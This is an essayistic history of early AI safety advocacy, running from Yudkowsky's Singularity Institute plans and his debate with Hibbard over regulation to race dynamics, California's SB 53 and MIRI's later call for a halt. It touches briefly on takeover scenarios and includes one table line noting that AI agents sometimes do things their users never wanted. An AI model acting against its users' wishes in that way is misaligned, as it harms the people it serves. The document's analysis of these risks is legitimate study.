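Yudkowsky recognised the problem himself and in 2007 named it "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless he gets it. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt, so a person who simply multiplied probabilities by stakes would have to pay.

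The early case for acting on AI did not depend on probabilities like these. Yudkowsky's calculations used risks of 20, 60 and 90 per cent, and anyone who believed them would have reason to act even if only people alive today counted. One person's contribution may still have only a tiny chance of making the difference, but that is true of many sensible precautions. Suppose a thousand researchers could together reduce the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent. On average, each would reduce it by 1 in 100,000, which would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today.

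This answers the objection that the argument relies on tiny probabilities, but the probabilities may still be invented. Even a figure of 10 or 20 per cent may be little more than a guess, and sources that cite surveys still have to choose a figure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, and finds that a state acting in its own interest should pause if the risk of catastrophe is above a certain threshold. Its main estimate of that risk is 15 per cent, based partly on surveys in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction is often about 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of some very bad outcome. These findings are compatible with 15 per cent, but also with 8 or 25. If the threshold lies between 8 and 25 per cent, whether the state should pause depends on which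 estimate is chosen.

Guesses are especially dangerous when many people can act on them separately. Suppose that launching an AI would be a mistake, and that each of ten laboratories has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the odds favour it. There is then about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will launch. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas later called this the "unilateralist's curse". The laboratory that launches will tend to be the one that most overestimates the odds, so a laboratory that alone thinks a launch worthwhile should treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it is mistaken.

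But people who refuse to use numbers still have to choose. A government that permits or bans AI research has in effect judged the downsides of that choice acceptable, even if nobody has written down a percentage. With numbers, people can at least find out what they disagree about. Leitl could have replied to Yudkowsky that his delay would remove more danger than it added, and they could then have argued about the rate of safety progress and the chance of a nanowar.

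Yudkowsky's rule against trusting advice that changes when the assumptions change slightly also applies here. In the illustrative model, lowering the background hazard from 7 to 2.4 per cent a year changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting nine years, so the figures could not justify launching a dangerous AI at once. They gave a much stronger reason to find out how dangerous it was, since safety research would help at either rate if researchers could do it without hastening the launch.

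## How the weighing shaped early AI safety advocacy

The Singularity Institute began in July 2000 with the mission of creating a Friendly, self-improving AI. Twenty-five years later, its co-founder Yudkowsky was asking governments to stop everyone from creating a superintelligence. In both years he believed that humanity was running out of time and that most people were doing nothing about it, but the inaction he feared had changed from failing to build AI to failing to restrict it.

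### Selective support

In the questions and answers at the end of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky conceded that nothing in the world is perfectly safe, but said that, as far as he could tell, trying hard to develop Friendly AI was safer than not trying, waiting, or developing some other technology first. He gave this as the reason the Institute existed. The claim is only comparative, so it could be true of a project with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone if every alternative were worse.

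He called the Institute's policy *selective support*, meaning that people who wanted to change the order in which technologies arrived should pick the one they wanted first and speed it up. The Institute had started its own Friendly AI project, was urging other projects to adopt Friendly AI, and spread its ideas as widely as it could. The policy's great attraction was that a few people could start immediately, because each extra programmer helps a project a little. A campaign for a ban achieves little until it has enough political power to pass one.

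Selective support has a weakness when the favoured technology is AI. A Friendly AI project needs to know how to make a machine intelligent as well as how to give it good goals, and a rival can use the first kind of knowledge and ignore the second. Persuading rivals was therefore an essential part of the policy.

Yudkowsky did not want the government's help. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve Friendliness. In his view, a review board could do good only if there were so many leading projects that at least one understood less than the board, and meanwhile it would impose its ideas on all the others. He asked why a committee that could not solve AI would be able to solve Friendliness. But a regulator does not have to solve the problem, just as an inspector who could not design an aeroplane can still ask to see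 the results of its stress tests.

Yudkowsky's argument about verification was better. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that a self-copying machine encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check fairly easily whether engineers have done this. But Yudkowsky saw no way to check whether an AI's programmers had avoided rationalising when they explained their beliefs to it. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that looked modular but probably wasn't. He preferred informal pressure from people free to judge how well a project was going. If Congress tried to regulate AI, he expected the result to be "completely unworkable", probably something like Asimov's laws.

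In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had gone further. He wanted the project's supporters to oppose laws restricting AI research and to evade any that passed. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States, but that lesser restrictions might force the project to move to Australia or even China. He had already given up the idea of running the final program on computers across the Internet, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

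He also wanted to keep politics out of the most important decision, how to program the final AI. He considered letting the Institute's supporters, or even the whole planet, vote on it, but rejected both options. He thought the decision should belong to whoever knew the most about the machine, since that person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". To protect the engineers from the Institute's board, he proposed publishing the code, accounts and staff salaries so that the engineers could leave and start again elsewhere.

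### What to tell newcomers

These intentions gave the Institute good reason to be careful about publicity. Yudkowsky thought the safest path to the Singularity would require rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, and "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". He doubted this was possible, because someone else would spread the idea if the Institute did not. The plan therefore set out what to tell people and in what order.

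He guessed that at most one reader in a thousand would help, though an audience already comfortable with advanced technology might produce ten times as many helpers. An article with 50,000 ordinary readers would therefore bring in at most fifty. The Institute would begin with technical and science-fiction readers, move on to *Wired* and Silicon Valley, and address the general public only when it had to, or when it had the resources to handle a public controversy. If it could reach the Singularity without the subject becoming a political issue, he thought perhaps it should.

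Newcomers would start with what he called first-step documents, such as magazine articles. These would point readers to websites, which would lead to long technical works like the plan itself. He advised writers not to take readers up more than two of his "future shock levels" at a time. An article for people near the bottom of the scale could discuss AI and nanotechnology but should leave out the godlike "Powers".

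Yudkowsky set limits on this. "One mustn't lie to the reader," he wrote. A writer could leave things out, but the logic and the emotions had to stay the same when the reader learned the rest, a rule he called "invariance under the whole story". In his example, a writer who expects AI to rewrite the solar system molecule by molecule breaks the rule by describing a few intelligence-enhanced humans helping out with scientific advances, because readers of the longer works would discover that the writer didn't believe the description. The writer should stay vague instead. Yudkowsky also thought it fair to present the exciting part before the risks, but unethical to use the reader's excitement to argue that there were no risks.

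These rules protect readers who continue to the end, but by Yudkowsky's own account, many would not. Those who stopped early would be left with whatever future they had imagined, probably a much milder one, and would have less reason to object. Such vagueness is harder to defend when the writer hopes to transform the reader's planet than when he is advertising a hobby.

Eliezer Yudkowsky knew that people would ask what gave a small group the right to decide the fate of humanity. He tried to avoid the question by treating the design of the AI as engineering. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal to train machines on human happiness Yudkowsky later criticized, did not think the question could be avoided.

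### Hibbard's case for political control

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), Hibbard argued that the Institute had failed to see how important politics would be in making AI safe. Researchers might have good intentions, but the most powerful AI would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop, and those organisations would choose its values. Corporations would want profit, and governments would want political and military power. Only a strong public movement could make them protect everyone's interests, and it would need a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

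Yudkowsky answered the next day. Few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote, so the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, and he could not believe that a person with such deep understanding would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit. Anyone without that understanding would fail to get the AI they wanted, so people who fought over its values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

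Hibbard's other criticisms were more technical:

- He complained that the Institute's guidelines relied on undefined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", which a wealthy organisation could define to suit itself. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete and said he was working on it. But he had never meant the guidelines to compel anyone, and he saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on builders who opposed it.
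- Hibbard pointed out that the AI would have to be superintelligent before it could work out what "friendliness" meant, and that the Institute had not specified what values would guide it until then. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should not be acting in the real world at all. If it had to, it should probably do what its programmer said. He agreed that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI.
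- Hibbard thought the Institute relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, and that intelligence must grow out of sensory experience and learning from reward. Yudkowsky thought that learning from reward was itself a result of Bayesian reasoning, and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine.

Yudkowsky also listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required. More than twenty years later, some of them have held up much better than others.

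| What Yudkowsky said Hibbard was assuming | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful tool that serves its users' short-term goals | Mostly true, but AI agents sometimes do things their users never wanted |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same methods | Roughly true of the leading companies, though better algorithms also matter |
| AI improves gradually, with no sudden takeoff and no decisive "first" AI | True so far |
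| Anyone can make an AI that reliably has whatever morality they choose | False |
| Government staff can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | False, though they can learn something by testing the finished system |
| The public and the builders want different things, officials can understand the difference, and it matters more than the builders' greater competence | Partly true, for example in disputes over privacy |

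Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful AI but too optimistic about how easily its owners could control it. If nobody can reliably give an AI the values they choose, a government cannot get a safe one by ordering a company to build it. The government can order the company to wait, but neither man wanted that in 2003.

Ben Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about speed, since regulation and careful review would be much more useful if AI developed gradually. Later that month, Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the other members, agreeing that speed mattered. He expected real machine intelligence to be decades away, and the Singularity to follow years or decades after that. He therefore thought regulation would be counterproductive for the moment, but expected the public to demand it once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence.

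Hibbard thought a ban on AI would be technically impossible and that unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. He favored regulation as the best of "a set of bad alternatives". Designers would have to convince regulators that their work was safe, and could not avoid this by saying that officials were too stupid to understand it. Outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff while competing with companies and perhaps a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Hibbard was less convincing about countries without regulation. He called them a "disturbing problem" but hoped that the remaining non-democracies would gradually disappear. Many have not, and China now has some of the world's leading AI companies.

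Hibbard also accused the Institute's supporters of contempt for democracy and ordinary people. Their attitude reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and he warned that such movements always cause misery when they win power. The accusation was harsh, since Yudkowsky wanted an AI that represented the whole species and gave its programmers no special say, but he also wanted a few engineers to build and launch it without asking anyone.

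Hibbard writes in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* that he was still making the political case in 2016, when he answered a White House request for information with a submission on transparency in AI.

### A prediction about regulation

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a limited test of Yudkowsky's prediction that any regulation would be unworkable. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and can be penalized for not following it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within fifteen days. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

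Yudkowsky expected politicians to tell engineers how to design an AI's mind. California's law instead mostly requires companies to explain their own precautions and follow them, and nothing in it resembles Asimov's laws. It is workable in the modest sense that companies can do this, and several of the largest have published frameworks.

It is much too early to know whether SB 53 makes anyone safer, because it has been in force for less than a year and the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. As McCandlish's warning about the 10²⁶ threshold implies, the law may miss some very capable models. A company could also obey every clause and still build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that no law could be objectively verifiable in court and also guarantee a Friendly AI. SB 53 does not disprove this, because it is not meant to guarantee one. His prediction was also about Congress, which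 has not passed a comparable law.

### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky's admissions to Hibbard came only months after he had lost confidence in his own earlier plans. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising in late 2002 what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have done if it had worked. He had no code ready to run, but he refused to take comfort from that because he had intended to build the AI and run it, which he compared to building a gun, loading it, putting it to his head and pulling the trigger.

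Until then, he had defended his project by comparing it with others, arguing that if he delayed, people who cared nothing about Friendliness would build advanced AI first. He now saw that his could be the best project in the world and still kill everyone, because he was "not being graded on a curve". He had accepted the risk of a fundamental mistake in his arguments, but the possibility had never seemed real to him. He concluded that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready."

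He thought this was very hard for people in the field to say. Audiences and investors admired researchers who had code or needed only money to start writing it, but had no respect for someone who intended to build an AI and was still trying to find out how to do it safely.

None of this refutes the method of comparing risks, because Yudkowsky's mistake was in how he applied it. He had badly underestimated the chance that his own project would cause the catastrophe, and once he corrected that estimate, holding back became a serious option.

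At this stage, "stop" meant only that he should stop preparing to write the program, not that the world should stop. According to a message quoted in the comments on the essay, he wrote in December 2002 that he would like to see somebody work on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would need at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal obstacles. Humanity was not paying enough attention to support such work, and computers kept getting faster, so the Institute continued to work on AI.

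The comments also contain a sharp objection from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later. Legg expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and its work would never be used. He preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whatever its faults. Vladimir Nesov, another member, answered that there was no point in reaching AGI faster without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome.

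Whether Legg or Nesov is right depends on how much protection partial safety gives. Suppose a very careful team has a 10 per cent chance of being first and, if it is, a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A hastier team has a 50 per cent chance of being first and a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if anyone else is first the risk is 90 per cent. Supporting the careful team leaves a total risk of 81.5 per cent, while supporting the hasty one leaves 65 per cent, so Legg is right. But if the hasty team's safety measures cut the risk only from 90 to 88 per cent, supporting it leaves a total risk of 89 per cent, and the careful team is the better choice. Nesov thought safety required such precision that getting it nearly right would be no better than getting it badly wrong.

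### Local and majoritarian strategies

By 2006 Yudkowsky could explain more clearly why he preferred a small project to a political campaign. In the August draft of his chapter for the book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. Some need everybody, and he dismissed these as unworkable because a single small group can defeat them. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's governments. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

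He accepted that a majoritarian strategy could work for people who had decades to build a movement. But history books focus on the movements that succeeded and leave out the far larger number that failed. He wrote that a hundred million dollars is hard to raise, but much easier to get than global political change.

The choice also depended on what the first powerful AI could do. If that AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones, it would be enough for most developers to behave well. Yudkowsky suggested that a law might then require researchers to publish their Friendliness strategies, which is fairly close to what California now does. But he thought a sharp jump in intelligence was likely, in which case the first AI might decide the outcome before any majority could act. Somebody would then have to make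 sure the first AI was Friendly.

That did not explain why anyone outside the small group should help. In May 2006 Yudkowsky ended a speech at the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University, by challenging his audience to work for a good Singularity or go home to their televisions. The following month, in a message to the SL4 list titled *Cold-War Disarmament Activism*, Fox (2006) compared this challenge with the appeals for nuclear disarmament that scientists such as Carl Sagan had made in the 1980s. The danger of nuclear extinction had since fallen sharply, although most people who wanted humanity to survive had given the movement no time or money.

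Joshua Fox concluded that the obvious remedy may make things worse, as nuclear disarmament might have upset a balance of terror that may have kept the peace. He also concluded that a person who is unsure whether the work will help may reasonably decide not to do it. Even Kurzweil had suggested that because nobody could know how to create Friendliness, people should promote democracy, human rights and prosperity and hope for the best. Fox admired the activists and was not telling them to give up, but he asked how they would answer potential supporters who thought this way.

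The Cold War is weak evidence that inaction is safe. The world got through it once, with several narrow escapes, and might not do so again. Ordinary citizens could also leave the problem alone because thousands of diplomats, officers and scientists were already working to prevent a nuclear war. In 2006 only a handful of people worked on the safety of advanced AI, so one more person could make a much bigger difference. Fox's doubt about whether anyone knew how to help was harder to answer, especially since Yudkowsky no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*.

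### From building an AI to seeding research

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which the Institute published in 2010, was much more cautious than the organization's early plans. Yudkowsky and colleagues did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen and did not predict that it would go badly. They could not be confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but could not rule it out, and thought safety plans should allow for both possibilities. They still considered a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce, because AI promised enormous benefits and a competitive advantage to whoever had it.

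The paper recommended starting with work whose benefits would grow over time. Computer scientists could study how a program might rewrite itself without changing its goals. Others could investigate brain emulation, build models of the risks, or look for ways to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety might win. The Institute was too small to do all this, so it hoped to "get the ball rolling" through conferences, visiting fellowships and papers. Promoting Friendly AI remained its main approach. In a video that circulated in 2011, Yudkowsky still described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one.

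In August 2010, a member of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, asked why AI deserved priority over other dangers. *Other Existential Risks* (2010) interpreted the Institute as claiming that its work was the best way for an organisation of its size to prevent a global catastrophe, and that donating to it was the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk. The first claim required a numerical comparison with work on other dangers, which the Institute had not published.

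The post also examined the usual reasons for concentrating on AI. It accepted that a Friendly AI would reduce every other risk, but argued that humanity might have to survive those risks for a long time without one. Others argued that extra work on AI risk would do more good because the problem received very little attention. The post answered that people may neglect a problem because they can do nothing about it.

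The author was also unwilling to trust Yudkowsky just because he was clever. Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, turned from mathematics to human survival in 1970, but he was hopeless at politics. He once had to ask whether an inconclusive election meant that France would no longer have a president.

The most useful reply came from a member addressed as Carl, who explained why some dangers already received attention. Governments prepare for epidemics and nuclear wars that would fall far short of extinction, and this work also gives some protection against the worst cases. In 2010 there was no comparable small-scale AI disaster to prepare for, so hardly anyone was preparing for a large one. Carl also noted that the time left until 2100 was one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI, which made it unreasonable to assume that nothing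 would happen.

The challenge was fair, and estimates like Ord's answer only part of it. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, three times his figure for engineered pandemics. But the bigger risk is not always the better one to work on, and nobody can measure how much an extra dollar would reduce either risk. The author added a note in 2014 saying that the Institute had changed a great deal and that the criticisms no longer applied.

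*AI Risk and Opportunity*, a later series on LessWrong, considered a wider range of strategies, including raising awareness of the danger, forming a Friendly AI team and finding ways to confine an AGI. By 2013 the Institute, now called MIRI, had amended its mission statement so that it would build an AI only "as necessary".

### Whether the Institute helped to start the race

Some of Yudkowsky's influence on the AI companies is well documented. In 2010 he introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of the first backers of DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014. The following year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done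 "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", crediting him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman's argument in the email is close to the one the Institute made in 2001. If somebody is going to build the technology anyway, a group that thinks it is more responsible than the others has a reason to build it first. But each new group gives the others one more rival to worry about.

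We can only guess how much difference Yudkowsky made. Altman's compliment may not be reliable evidence, since he had reasons to enjoy paying it to one of his fiercest critics. DeepMind might have found another investor. The breakthrough that convinced technology companies to spend heavily on neural networks came in 2012, from three University of Toronto researchers who had entered an image-recognition contest and are not known to have been influenced by the Institute. Companies would probably have raced to develop AI without Yudkowsky, though perhaps a little later and with different people in charge.

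In 2025, people who had argued about the Institute's plans for two decades returned to the question. One of them had urged the Institute in 2004 to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and explore ways of enhancing human intelligence, instead of trying to build a Friendly AI. He now argued that the Friendly AI plan had been bad even given what people knew at the time, because a small team working fast and in secret would easily miss problems it did not know existed. Cryptographers have published security proofs for their whole profession to examine, and discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. A secret AI project would get far less scrutiny while working on a much harder problem. He also thought the plan had made it difficult for people calling for a pause to attract attention and money.

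A defender replied that the critic was confusing the Institute's attempt to build a Friendly AI with its publicity about how important superintelligence would be. The attempt probably did little to start a race, because DeepMind's founders are unlikely to have expected it to succeed. The publicity may well have made AI arrive sooner, but it also created much of the field of AI safety. Another participant asked for evidence that the plan had held back calls for a pause, and the discussion produced little of it.

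The distinction is helpful, but it makes the publicity harder to judge. If AGI takes 10,000 researcher-years to build and another 1,000 to make safe, then with 500 people building it and ten working on safety, AGI will arrive in twenty years and the safety work will finish in a hundred. If publicity brings in a hundred more builders and twenty more safety researchers, AGI will arrive in about seventeen years and the safety work will finish in about thirty-three. The publicity cuts the gap from eighty years to about seventeen, even though five out of six recruits are builders. But the safety work still finishes too late, so the only practical effect is to bring the danger more than three years closer. The publicity helps only if something else, such as a pause, covers the rest of the gap.

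Some safety research may also have sped up AI directly. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the field, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of "alignment research" towards making their systems more capable. The best-known possible example is training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, developed an early version in 2017, partly for safety, and OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT. It made models more useful as well as better behaved. Nobody knows how soon someone else would have found another way to make chatbots useful, so it is unclear whether the world would be safer without the technique.

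### From building to halting

Yudkowsky gradually gave up the plan to build a Friendly AI. Around 2015, MIRI's leaders became more interested in a limited AI that would carry out one task and prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI than in one that would look after the whole future. This was still a local strategy, since one competent group might be able to carry it out. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private, partly to avoid helping people who were building AI less carefully. In 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed.

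The secrecy differed sharply from the open organisation Yudkowsky had imagined in 1999, and it drew criticism. A reader of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent in recent years, and thought that withholding most of its work was a poor way to raise money from the public.

Yudkowsky's hopes had faded before the research failed. A commenter on *What just happened*, another retrospective, recalled an interview in which he said, "I did my crying in 2015". The commenter took this to mean that the founding of OpenAI had convinced Yudkowsky that superintelligence would arrive before anyone could make it safe.

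In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. The same year, MIRI began putting public communication and work towards an international agreement ahead of its own research. The treaty that he and Soares proposed in 2025 followed from this. In 1999 Yudkowsky had advised writers to keep the most shocking ideas out of anything a newcomer might read first, but he and Soares put the prediction that everyone would die on the cover of their book.

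Many people who share his fears have not followed him. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, wrote that people concerned with AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. One wants to reach superintelligence quickly but safely, much as the Institute did in 2001, and the other does not want anyone to race there. The Effective Altruism Forum member who quoted him concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement's money and influence was in the first camp.

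In 2006 Yudkowsky dismissed any strategy that one small group could defeat, and a ban on superintelligence seems to be such a strategy. His answer is that the strongest countries must be willing to use force. If they are prepared to find and destroy an illegal data centre, they do not need everybody to agree, and the ban becomes a majoritarian strategy. But his 2006 chapter also said that building a majoritarian movement usually takes decades. MIRI made the ban its priority only in 2023, after more than twenty years of looking for a local solution. It might have got further by starting earlier, but few politicians would have listened to a warning about superintelligence before they had seen a machine that could hold a conversation.
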